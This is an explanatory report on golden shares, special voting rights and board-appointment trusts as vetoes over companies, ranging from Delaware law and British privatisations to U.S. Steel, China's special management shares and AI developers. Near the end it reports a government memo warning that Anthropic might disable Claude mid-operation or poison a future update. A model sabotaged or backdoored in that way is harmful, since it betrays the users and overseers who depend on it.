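# Golden shares, purpose trusts and special voting rights as vetoes over AI companies

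## How voting power can be separated from ownership

The people who own most of a company's shares normally have most of the votes. A special voting right instead gives a person or body with a tiny stake, or none, the power to block certain decisions, choose directors or outvote everyone else. Governments made such rights familiar in the 1980s and 1990s, when they sold state companies to private investors and often kept a single "golden share". According to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing note from the European Corporate Governance Institute, that share could carry a veto over mergers, a right to appoint board members or a block on changes to the company's structure.

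Two of the largest AI developers separate the power to choose directors from ownership. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the directors. Both arrangements rely on the ordinary corporation law of Delaware, the US state where both companies are incorporated.

### Shares and the charter

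An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2024) sets one vote per share as the default, which a company can change in its certificate of incorporation. This certificate, or charter, is the founding document that creates the company's classes of stock and sets their rights.

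Section 151 of the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, and attach other "special rights" to them. A class can also carry rights that switch on or off with outside events, including a decision by any person or body, provided that the charter or the board resolution creating the stock spells out how this works.

Technology founders have used this freedom for years. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, a law-school text, gives Facebook, Google and Twitter as examples of companies whose founders got shares with ten votes each while the public got one vote or none. If a fraction x of the shares carry ten votes and the rest carry one, holders of the ten-vote shares have a majority when 10x > 1 − x, which means x is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. A company that issues non-voting shares can leave its insiders in control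 however small their economic stake, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (2023). Bumble, a dating-app company, had tied votes to the identity of the owner. Laster, the judge in the case, described the charter as giving each share one vote, or ten if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone held it, and he upheld the clause.

### From shareholders to managers

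Under § 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors, rather than the shareholders, manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. The board usually picks the officers, including the chief executive, who make daily decisions. Shareholders also vote directly on a few large matters, such as mergers, the sale of substantially all the assets and most charter amendments, but the board normally has to act first.

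A charter can let one class of stock elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. But a director put on the board by a trust, a government or a venture fund owes the company and its stockholders the same duties as any other director. The duty of care includes gathering the material information reasonably available before a decision, and the duty of loyalty rules out self-dealing and bad faith. A director who simply follows the orders of whoever put them on the board may breach these duties.

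### One company, three powers

Larch, an invented company, has five directors, 100 ordinary shares and one special share. A charity holds the special share, which has no claim on profits. A rival proposes a merger that would pay $100,000 for each ordinary share, up from a value of $60,000 each the day before. The board must approve the merger first, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it.

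Suppose the charter gives the charity a veto over mergers. The charity can then block a deal even if all five directors and all the ordinary shareholders want it. Refusing would cost the ordinary shareholders $40,000 a share, or $4 million in total, but would cost the charity nothing. The charity's indifference to price is the reason to give a veto to an outsider, and also a good reason for investors to be wary of it.

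The charity can only refuse a deal. It cannot make Larch find a gentler buyer, protect the research budget or replace the chief executive. Its veto also applies only to the transactions described in the clause. If the clause covers only mergers, the rival can try to buy the ordinary shares from their owners one by one, or make Larch a loan that converts into stock.

MPower Financing, a Delaware company that lends to international students, came under its lenders' control in roughly that second way in 2025. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) set out the facts in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* after the other shareholders sued. MPower was about to breach a debt covenant that required $17 million in cash. Two funds that already held 25.5% of its common stock offered rescue finance in return for converting nearly $109 million of debt into shares, which would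 raise their stake to almost 85%. They also got the right to name seven directors, and MPower now needs their written consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, change its corporate documents, hire or fire managers, or file for bankruptcy. Nobody signed a merger agreement, so a veto over mergers alone would not have applied to the deal.

A long enough list of vetoes starts to resemble command. Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, had a contract that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen categories of action. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) found that these categories covered virtually everything the board could do, so Moelis was managing the company instead of the board. Laster struck down the consent requirements but added that Moelis could have had most of what he wanted through the charter, even in "a single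 golden share". Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, report that the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026 because the challenge came too late. The reversal did not disturb the practical observation that someone who must approve every proposal is in the position of a board reviewing its managers.

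Suppose the charity instead has the right to appoint three of Larch's five directors. Anthropic's trust has this kind of power through its Class T share, and the OpenAI Foundation has it through OpenAI's Class N stock. The charity has no vote on the merger, but its three directors can keep the merger from reaching the shareholders by refusing to approve it. However, they may decide that $100,000 is a good price, and in a conventional corporation their duties may leave them little choice. The charity can then replace them, which works if it hears of the deal before the board signs. Once the board has signed, the new directors take over a company already bound by the contract, and once the merger closes, the buyer owns the company.

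A right to appoint directors affects a company's decisions late, and through the directors' judgement rather than the charity's own. In exchange, it covers more decisions, because the board decides on the chief executive, the budget and the release of products. A board majority can also initiate action as well as block it.

Finally, if the special share carries 101 votes on general matters and the ordinary shares carry 100 in total, the charity has 101 of 201 votes, or 50.2%, and can defeat the merger alone. It can also elect the whole board if no other class has reserved seats. But it has no vote on the many decisions that boards make by themselves, as MPower's shareholders found. In March 2025, two groups that together owned more than half of the stock wrote to the board to object to the financing and ask for a shareholder vote. A committee of the board approved the deal on 28 March, and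 no shareholder vote took place.

The proposed merger is only one kind of decision. Others at Larch would come out differently:

| Decision | Veto over mergers | Right to elect three of five directors | 101 of 201 general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board considers dismissing the chief executive | No say | The charity's directors can carry or defeat the motion | No vote, but the charity can replace directors afterwards |
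| The board considers an exclusive licence of Larch's main product to the rival | No say, unless the clause covers licences | The charity's directors can carry or defeat the motion | No vote, unless the licence amounts to a sale of substantially all the assets |
| The charity wants a merger and the board does not | No say | The charity can appoint directors who favour it, but the ordinary shareholders must still approve | The charity can replace the board and then vote the merger through |

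Shareholders may try to delete the special share from the charter. Under § 242 of the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. If the change would harm the powers or special rights of one class, that class must also approve it in a separate vote. The holder of a share that forms its own class can therefore block its abolition. But a class vote is not required for every change that harms shareholders. When Fox and Snap amended their charters to limit the liability of their officers, holders of non-voting shares claimed a class vote. Chief Justice Seitz (2024) ruled against them because the ability to sue officers was not a special right of their class.

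### The public benefit corporation

How much an appointment right can achieve depends on what the appointed directors may lawfully do. In a conventional Delaware corporation, they must seek long-term value for the stockholders, and may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. This rule constrains them most in a sale of control, when they must seek the best price reasonably available (the Revlon duty, named after a 1986 Delaware case). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors appointed by Larch's charity would face the same problem, however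 public-spirited they were.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit form that Delaware created in 2013 to loosen this constraint. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Under § 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's stated benefit, which is the responsible development and upkeep of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote the paper, all worked on the trust's design as outside counsel.

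The first written Delaware decision to explain what PBC directors owe came in the case of MPower, which is also a PBC. Its shareholders complained that the board's committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook held on 29 July 2026 that directors cannot be bound by a duty to get the best price when the statute requires them to balance three interests. The shareholders then lost on a safe harbour in § 365(b), under which a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read the last condition as a test for waste, which in practice means the company got nothing for what it gave. MPower had received cash it badly needed. The shareholders had conceded that the committee members were disinterested, and their complaint about the search for other offers concerned only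 one of the three interests.

Practitioners have taken the ruling as generous to boards. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, treat the safe harbour as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the deference courts give to ordinary business decisions. Cook was more guarded and left open whether courts should test the sale of a PBC for reasonableness, a stricter standard. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) also cautions that the directors won because nobody had pleaded a failure to balance, and that the record did not show they had balanced anything.

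This latitude does not push directors towards any particular outcome. Suppose Larch is a PBC that makes medicines, and a second bidder offers $85,000 a share and promises to keep its safety laboratory open. A conventional board selling for cash would have to prefer the $100,000 bid, but Larch's board may lawfully take either. Patients who wanted the laboratory kept could not sue, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit only every two years, against standards that the board adopts. It has also been easier to stop being a PBC since 2020, when, as Cooley notes, Delaware dropped the supermajority vote required to convert.

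At MPower, the new freedom protected directors who had handed control to lenders. Whether a PBC board defends its mission against financial pressure depends on who sits on it. The PBC form therefore makes the right to pick directors more valuable. This fits Morley and colleagues' account of Anthropic's design, in which the company first became a PBC and then added the trust.

### Five questions to ask of a special right

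Names such as "golden share" say little about what a particular right is worth. Five questions say more.

1. What does it cover? A veto over mergers misses a debt conversion like MPower's. A right to elect three directors means less if the board can grow from five seats to nine, or if the charter gives other directors more than one vote each, as Delaware law permits.
2. Who holds it? Governments change at elections, founders quarrel or retire, and trustees may choose their own successors. It matters too whether the holder gains or loses money by the decision.
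3. What does the holder get to know? A holder who learns of a deal after the board has signed it has usually lost. Some charters therefore require advance notice of major decisions, and a separate agreement may give access to the company's information, with exceptions.
4. Who can override it? The separate class vote protects a special share against an ordinary amendment, but the documents that create the right can contain their own exit. At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.
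5. Who can enforce it? Only holders of at least 2% of a PBC's shares, or of $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed, can sue over the balancing duty. A trust for a purpose has no named beneficiaries to go to court at all, so its founders have to give that right to someone else, and the candidates with the most interest in using it are often the investors whom the trust is there to restrain.

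## Government golden shares in privatised companies

British ministers in the 1980s wanted to sell state companies without losing all say over who later owned them. Michael Jack, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the government kept special shares only where it needed "specific limited powers" over a company's future ownership, control or conduct (Hansard, 1996). By December 1987 it held twelve special shares, including those in British Telecom, British Gas and the ferry operator Sealink, according to a list in Hansard.

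Most of these shares came with the same few clauses in the company's articles of association, the British counterpart of a charter. One clause capped any shareholder, or group acting together, at 15% of the shares and let the board take away the votes on any excess. A second let the minister redeem the special share by returning it to the company for its face value, usually £1. A third barred shareholders from amending the first two without the minister's written consent.

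The government's power over takeovers was therefore indirect. The special share protected the cap that kept bidders out. Removing the cap required a 75% shareholder vote and the minister's signature.

Ministers could redeem most golden shares whenever they chose, but a few had expiry dates. The Jaguar share dated from August 1984 and was due to lapse on 31 December 1990. According to Hansard (1986), its official purpose was to protect the carmaker from unwelcome bids "in its formative years". Enterprise Oil's share was due to be redeemed at the end of 1988, according to Hansard (1988). The argument for an expiry date was that managers protected from takeover have less reason to run their company well. In *Special Shares in Electricity Generators*, Guise told Margaret Thatcher that permanent protection was "bound to sustain inefficiencies" and that the share should disappear after five years.

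### What one set of articles does

Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines and the nuclear propulsion units for submarines, so its special share has no expiry date and more clauses than most. The 2022 version of its articles works as follows.

- Article 18 opens by limiting who may hold the share to a minister or someone acting for the Crown. The government cannot sell its veto to a bidder.
- Article 18(a) lists the provisions that the company cannot amend without the minister's written consent, starting with Article 18 itself. The company also needs that consent to wind itself up voluntarily.
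- Article 18(b) deals with a quieter way round the veto, which is to leave a protected clause alone and redefine its terms. The company must give notice of any change to the definitions, and the minister has 20 business days to object. If the minister does not reply, the change can go ahead.
- Article 18(c) to (e) bars the board from disposing of a material part of the nuclear business, or of the whole group, without consent. "Material" means at least a quarter of the net assets or of the average profits over three years. Issuing new shares in a subsidiary counts as a disposal if the group loses control of it.
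- Article 18(f) to (h) lets the minister attend and speak at shareholder meetings but not vote. If the company is wound up, the minister gets back the capital paid on the share and nothing more. The minister can also have the share redeemed at any time.
- Article 54 requires every foreign shareholder to stay below 15% of the votes. The board must tell anyone who reaches the limit to sell within 21 days, and must try to sell the shares itself if they refuse. Meanwhile the chairman of the shareholder meeting controls their votes.
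- Article 110 requires the chief executive and the chairman to be British, American or EU citizens, and at least one of them to be British. Non-British directors can make up no more than half the board.

The drafters anticipated many situations, including the dilution of a subsidiary, which is similar to the debt conversion at MPower. But a stand-alone sale of 24% of the nuclear business needs no consent, and foreign investors who each stay under 15% can together own most of the company. Jack also stressed that special shares did not let ministers interfere in a company's day-to-day conduct. The holder can also loosen the limits. Nicholas Ridley, the trade and industry secretary, raised the foreign-ownership limits at Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace in August 1989, after reaching agreement with the European Commission (Hansard, 1989).

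### Britoil

When the government sold Britoil, a North Sea oil producer based in Glasgow, ministers presented the special share as a guarantee of the company's independence. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, said in 1982 that it would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government found unacceptable. The share let the government replace the entire board, so a buyer might own the company without running it, but it did not prevent anyone from buying the stock.

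BP tested this in December 1987. NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected* reported the Treasury's reply that it would use the share to keep BP from taking control. In a January letter to the leader of the opposition, Thatcher (1988) repeated the intention but tied it to "present circumstances". Lawson, by now chancellor, was vaguer still on 11 January, promising to use the powers for as long as the national interest required (Hansard, 1988). BP went on buying, and by late February it owned about 80% of the ordinary shares.

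On 23 February Lawson announced a bargain, which Hansard (1988) sets out. The government would leave its rights unused as long as BP kept a series of undertakings:

- to raise the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%
- to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million for the two companies in 1988
- to run the combined British business from Glasgow, and keep total staff in Glasgow and Aberdeen from falling because of the takeover
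- to give Britoil a chairman with no previous BP connections, and agree the appointment of that chairman and most other non-executive directors with the government

John Smith, for the opposition, called this a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and pointed out that the share was supposed to protect Britoil's independence, which the company had already lost. Alex Salmond, a Scottish Nationalist, said that BP's target for 1990 was below the two companies' combined spending on exploration in 1985. Lawson answered that the oil price had collapsed since then.

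The government kept the share for more than two years to hold BP to its promises. In July 1990 the energy minister, Peter Morrison, declared that BP had met them all, and the government redeemed the share. He said that reserves were up 24.5%, that just under 90 wells were planned for the year, compared with 52 in 1988, and that there were about 500 more jobs (Hansard, 1990). The House of Commons energy committee had advised the government to keep the share for the time being, and had doubted that BP had honoured the spirit of its assurances on Scottish jobs. McGregor, in the *Herald*, described the government's line on BP as "considerably softer" than the committee's.

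Frank Dobson, for the opposition, objected that BP's drilling total included wells on acreage the company had since sold. By Morrison's own breakdown, BP would operate only 39 of the 87 wells, and partners or other companies would drill the rest.

It is hard to know how much of this BP would have done anyway. Morrison boasted that new investment across the North Sea had reached a record £3.7 billion, so other companies were spending freely without being subject to a golden share. BP's decision to move the business's headquarters to Glasgow looks more like a real concession, since the oil price did not require it. The spending promise ran only up to 1990, and Morrison said that BP could then operate like any other oil company.

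### Jaguar

The Jaguar share was more strictly a block on takeovers. Until the end of 1990, nobody could own more than 15% of the company unless the trade secretary and 75% of the voting shareholders agreed to lift the cap. By autumn 1989 Jaguar needed money for new models, and both General Motors and Ford wanted to provide it. *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (Prokesch, 1989) reports that Jaguar's chairman, John Egan, preferred General Motors, which was negotiating for a large stake short of a takeover.

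On 31 October Ridley told Parliament that he would consent to lifting the cap if the shareholders voted for it. He had informed Jaguar's management but not consulted it, and *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar* (Prokesch, 1989) reported that the company was surprised. Within three days Ford had announced an agreed bid of nearly $2.38 billion for the whole company.

Ridley neither asked for nor received anything in return. Bryan Gould, for the opposition, asked why he had not bargained for assurances "while he still had a negotiating card in his hand". Ridley replied that the board and shareholders should judge the company's interests, and that the share would expire in fourteen months anyway (Hansard, 1989). He added that it had never given the government control over factories, research or new models. One of his own backbenchers said that both bidders had already promised to keep research and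 corporate control in Coventry, but ministers had not secured those promises and no longer had the share to enforce them.

Lawson's use of the Britoil share weakens part of this defence, because he had traded it for an exploration budget even though it gave ministers no direct say over such budgets either. The expiry date is a better excuse, since a bidder who disliked Ridley's terms could have waited. Ridley's own views mattered at least as much. In December he told Parliament that he did not "particularly like special shares", because they might force him into a choice that looked partial (Hansard, 1989).

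### Embraer

Brazil kept a golden share in Embraer, the aircraft maker it privatised in 1994. The share's powers include vetoes over a change of control, a new logo, the creation or alteration of military programmes, the training of outsiders in military technology and any halt to the supply of spare parts for military aircraft.

Boeing wanted to buy Embraer outright, but Brazilian officials refused to see it become a subsidiary like those Boeing runs in Australia and Britain. Reuters' *Boeing willing to preserve Brazil's 'golden share' in Embraer deal* reported that Boeing then sought a structure that would preserve the government's vetoes and protect its defence programmes. Under the deal the two companies announced in July 2018, Embraer would keep the military business and Boeing would take 80% of a new company holding the commercial aircraft operations. Boeing (2019) described a second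 joint venture to promote a multi-mission aircraft.

Jair Bolsonaro became president on 1 January 2019 and voiced doubts about the deal within days, which sent Embraer's shares down sharply. On 10 January, his office said he would not use the veto because the final proposal preserved Brazil's sovereignty and national interests (The Jakarta Post, 2019). Boeing had made the main concession by then. It abandoned the purchase in April 2020, so it is unknown how well the arrangement would have protected Brazil.

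### The revival

Governments, including China's, have returned to golden shares in the 2020s. The American example came from Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel, which took a year and a half and faced opposition from the steelworkers' union and politicians of both parties. The president could block the deal on national security grounds. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that this threat led Nippon Steel to raise its investment commitments to $11 billion and offer the government a golden share. The share gives the government a veto that continues after the deal has closed.

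The U.S. Steel golden share is a single share of Class G preferred stock. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) lists changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, relocating it abroad and closing production facilities among the decisions the government can block. A list published by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in June 2025 also included delaying the promised investment and moving jobs or production overseas. In a separate security agreement, according to Holland & Knight (2025), U.S. Steel agreed to keep enough American capacity to meet market demand, and Nippon Steel promised not to interfere when its new subsidiary seeks trade protection. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies whose deals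 it reviews.

The veto over U.S. Steel has an unusual holder. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reported that the amended charter gives it to Donald Trump personally, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments once he leaves office. In November 2025 Trump delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, and appointed David Shapiro, another Commerce official, to the board (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). Both serve until they leave government or Trump decides otherwise. In Britain, by contrast, a minister who held a special share could be replaced by another minister during the same government.

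The administration had used its leverage before it made those appointments. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that the plant would stop processing steel slabs but that they would still be paid. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick called the chief executive and said the administration would invoke the golden share. The company dropped the plan the same month in response, so nobody tested whether a plant that stops processing slabs but keeps paying its workers counts as closed under the charter.

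Britain's newest golden share is much narrower. The government obtained it in December 2024, when it agreed to the £3.6 billion takeover of Royal Mail's parent by EP Group, the company of the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský. Royal Mail needs the government's approval to change its owner or to move its headquarters or tax residence abroad. The Australian shipbuilder Austal volunteered for a similar arrangement, giving its government vetoes over its defence subsidiary, rights to information and an option to buy the subsidiary if control of Austal changes. ECGI describes this as a shield for the company against bidders. The option goes further than a veto because it lets the government buy the subsidiary, not just refuse a new owner.

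### Whether an unused veto has failed

No government formally vetoed the transaction or closure at issue in any of these disputes. The British shares failed to achieve the purpose ministers first gave for them, since Britoil and Jaguar both lost the independence the shares were meant to protect. A competing interpretation is that the threat of a veto was effective because it led the other side to offer concessions beforehand.

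Suppose a buyer would gain G from a deal and thinks the government will block it with probability p. Its expected gain is (1 − p)G if it offers nothing, and G − C if it guarantees approval by making concessions that cost C. The threat of a veto should therefore make the buyer willing to offer concessions that cost up to pG. If the buyer would gain £500 million and the chance of a veto is 40%, that limit is £200 million.

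Embraer and U.S. Steel fit this well. In both cases the other side had strong reason to believe the government would use its veto, and changed its plans before it did. Britoil fits less well, because BP bought most of the company despite a public threat, which suggests that it thought p was fairly low. Smith made the same point when he accused the government of letting BP call its bluff. But by then BP had paid for a company whose board Lawson could dismiss, which gave it a reason to settle.

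The Jaguar case does not fully support either reading. Ridley gave up the veto before any shareholder vote, so it did not fail under pressure, and he got nothing in return because he thought it wrong to ask. The veto was so close to expiring that a refusal could at most have delayed Ford. A veto's strength depends on how long it lasts and whether its holder is willing to be seen using it, and bidders can usually find out both.

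Even when the holder of a golden share won concessions, they did not always preserve what the share was created to protect. Scotland got an oil headquarters in exchange for an independent oil company. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much one values each, but the holder gave up the share's original purpose, which no one could force it to defend.

Judging golden shares by famous disputes also misses the vetoes that work perfectly, because the bidder stays away and there is no dispute to study. The best evidence on this deterrent effect comes from English and Welsh utilities, whose golden shares ended on dates known in advance. *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), Oxera's study for the European Commission, examined what happened to twelve regional electricity companies and ten water and sewerage companies when their 15% caps lost golden-share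 protection in 1995.

In electricity, buyers had acquired or merged with eleven of the twelve companies within two years of the golden shares' expiry on 31 March 1995. The first bidder, the conglomerate Trafalgar House, announced its interest in Northern Electric in December 1994. The government said the next day that it would keep its golden shares until they expired, and the bid lapsed in March. In water, the first bid came two months after expiry, but buyers took over only two of the ten companies in the first two years. Analysts at the time attributed the difference to water companies' weak cash flows and the risk of costlier environmental rules. The golden shares had therefore held back many bids in electricity and few in water, without any minister having to refuse one.

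Oxera also measured what the protection was worth to shareholders. It calculated each company's "abnormal" return by subtracting the London market's movement from the company's daily return. There was no abnormal return on the day the electricity companies' golden shares expired, as one would expect, since investors had known about the expiry for years. The day Trafalgar House announced its interest was more informative. Northern Electric's stock gained about 10% and the other eleven companies gained 6.6% on average, presumably because investors expected more bids. Northern had raised its dividend by 30% two days earlier, which makes the longer-run figures harder to interpret but affects the jump on the day less.

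Shareholders missed out on substantial sums, but these were smaller than the effect of an ordinary regulatory decision. When the electricity regulator said on 7 March 1995 that he might tighten price controls, the companies' shares fell by an average of 16% in a day. The government could also still stop a takeover after its golden shares had gone. In April 1996 it blocked bids for two of the electricity companies on competition grounds.

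The evidence that golden shares make companies perform worse is weaker. Oxera compared six European companies with similar firms not subject to special rights. Four tended to lag, at least in operating measures such as output per worker, but the Portuguese cement maker Cimpor and the British airport operator BAA outperformed their comparators. BAA produced €227,000 per employee, against an average of €125,000. Many of the comparators were foreign or still partly state-owned, and Oxera drew no strong conclusion. It put more weight on a study by Boardman and Laurin (2000), which covered 99 companies in several countries, controlled for other influences and found that golden shares significantly reduced long-term share returns.

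The Commission paid for Oxera's work while it was suing governments over their golden shares, though the mixed results for the six companies give little sign of advocacy. The larger limitation is that Oxera did not assess the wider social benefits of special rights in detail. Share prices can reflect what investors lost when the government kept bidders away from an electricity company, but not whether the public benefited.

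## State shares and state leverage in technology and AI companies

The British government kept golden shares in companies it sold. China's government has instead bought stakes in internet companies it never owned, usually about 1% of an operating subsidiary. These stakes are officially called "special management shares".

### China's special management shares

The Irish Times (2023) reported that China's media regulator advised state investors in 2016 to demand at least a 1% stake, a board seat and the right to review content. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* reports that in 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered all internet news services to adopt the "special management" system.

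The best-known deals followed a few years later. Kim's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1% of a subsidiary called Beijing ByteDance Technology to a state-owned company in April 2021, along with the right to appoint one director. According to NDTV, the subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, and Toutiao, its news app. Weibo, a Twitter-like service, also sold 1% of a subsidiary. In January 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba unit to tighten control over the group's video site and web browser. The unit appointed a director named Zhou Mo, and the regulator has a mid-level official of the same name.

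Company records document the stakes, but the powers attached to them are less certain. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance (*Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*) that the investments in ByteDance and Weibo's parent had let the government appoint a director, veto important corporate decisions and influence content more directly. She was generalising from what she had observed, and The Irish Times noted that the government's rights in many of the deals were unclear. The 2016 advice shows what the regulator wanted state investors to ask for, which may be more than they got.

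A shareholder with one director and 1% of the votes cannot block a decision without some further right. But the other directors know that the new shareholder is linked to the body that regulates their business, and that would make them listen even if the shareholder had no formal veto.

It is unclear whether these shares give the state a say over AI development. Alibaba and ByteDance both build large AI models, but the reported stakes are in units that run video, news and browsing services, and a director of one subsidiary has no formal say over research in another. The 2017 order might cover a chatbot that summarises the news, though none of these deals involved one.

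### The Intel stake

The US government earns money from its stake in the chipmaker Intel but has almost no control over the company and no seat on its board. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of awarded but unpaid grants into 9.9% of the company. The price was $20.47 a share, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*.

The government's Intel shares carry votes, although some accounts, including Forkast's, describe the stake as non-voting. Under the terms that Intel announced, the government must vote as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions, which makes the board harder to defeat. If every share votes, anyone who opposes the board needs more than half of the total, and therefore about 55.5% of the 90.1% that the government does not own.

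One term comes closer to a golden share. For five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51%. This makes going below 51% more expensive for Intel's other shareholders but does not forbid it.

### The talks about OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested to Donald Trump in early 2025 that the government take shares in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The idea became public in June 2026. Under the proposal the *Financial Times* reported on 2 July, each leading American AI company would put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests Alaska's oil wealth, according to a summary in Jordan News (*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). It was unclear whether OpenAI's competitors would agree.

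*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the conversations who described them as very preliminary. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act, the subsidy law under which the government acquired its Intel shares, does not cover AI labs. No agreement has become public since.

The reported terms include no veto and no board seat. Even with ordinary votes, a 5% shareholder could not choose any of OpenAI's directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. According to Fortune, the White House had not explained in June how it would use a stake. The known disagreement inside the administration was about the money. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent at the Treasury wanted to put the shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's new investment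 accounts for children.

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, explicitly proposed a public veto in a bill he introduced on 18 June. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The government would also get half the seats on each company's board.

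With exactly half of a company's stock, the commission could block any motion that needs a majority, provided that the stock carries its share of the votes, but it could not pass anything alone. To prevent dilution, the bill would require a company that issued more shares, even to pay its staff, to hand over half of the new equity, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The bill had no cosponsors when Columbia Gorge News checked in June.

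| | Size of stake | What the state earns | What the state can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese special management share | About 1% of a subsidiary | Very little | Content and some corporate decisions, according to outside observers |
| Intel stake | 9.9% | 9.9% of any gain | Nothing by itself |
| OpenAI proposal, as reported | About 5% | About 5% of any gain | Nothing |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Half of any gain | Anything that needs a majority of shareholders or directors |
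| U.S. Steel golden share | One share | Next to nothing | Named decisions, such as closing plants |

### Leverage that needs no share

A government can also block an AI company's decisions without owning any of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI in 2025 because its restructuring needed their assent. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June. These measures had the effect of a veto over product releases for the days or weeks they lasted.

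Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was over the company's refusal to allow two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones but prohibited both uses. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

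In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's leaders that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

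Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which came to opposite conclusions. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and punished the company without a hearing. The first statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The government's whole rationale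 was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later retreated from that claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future update. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

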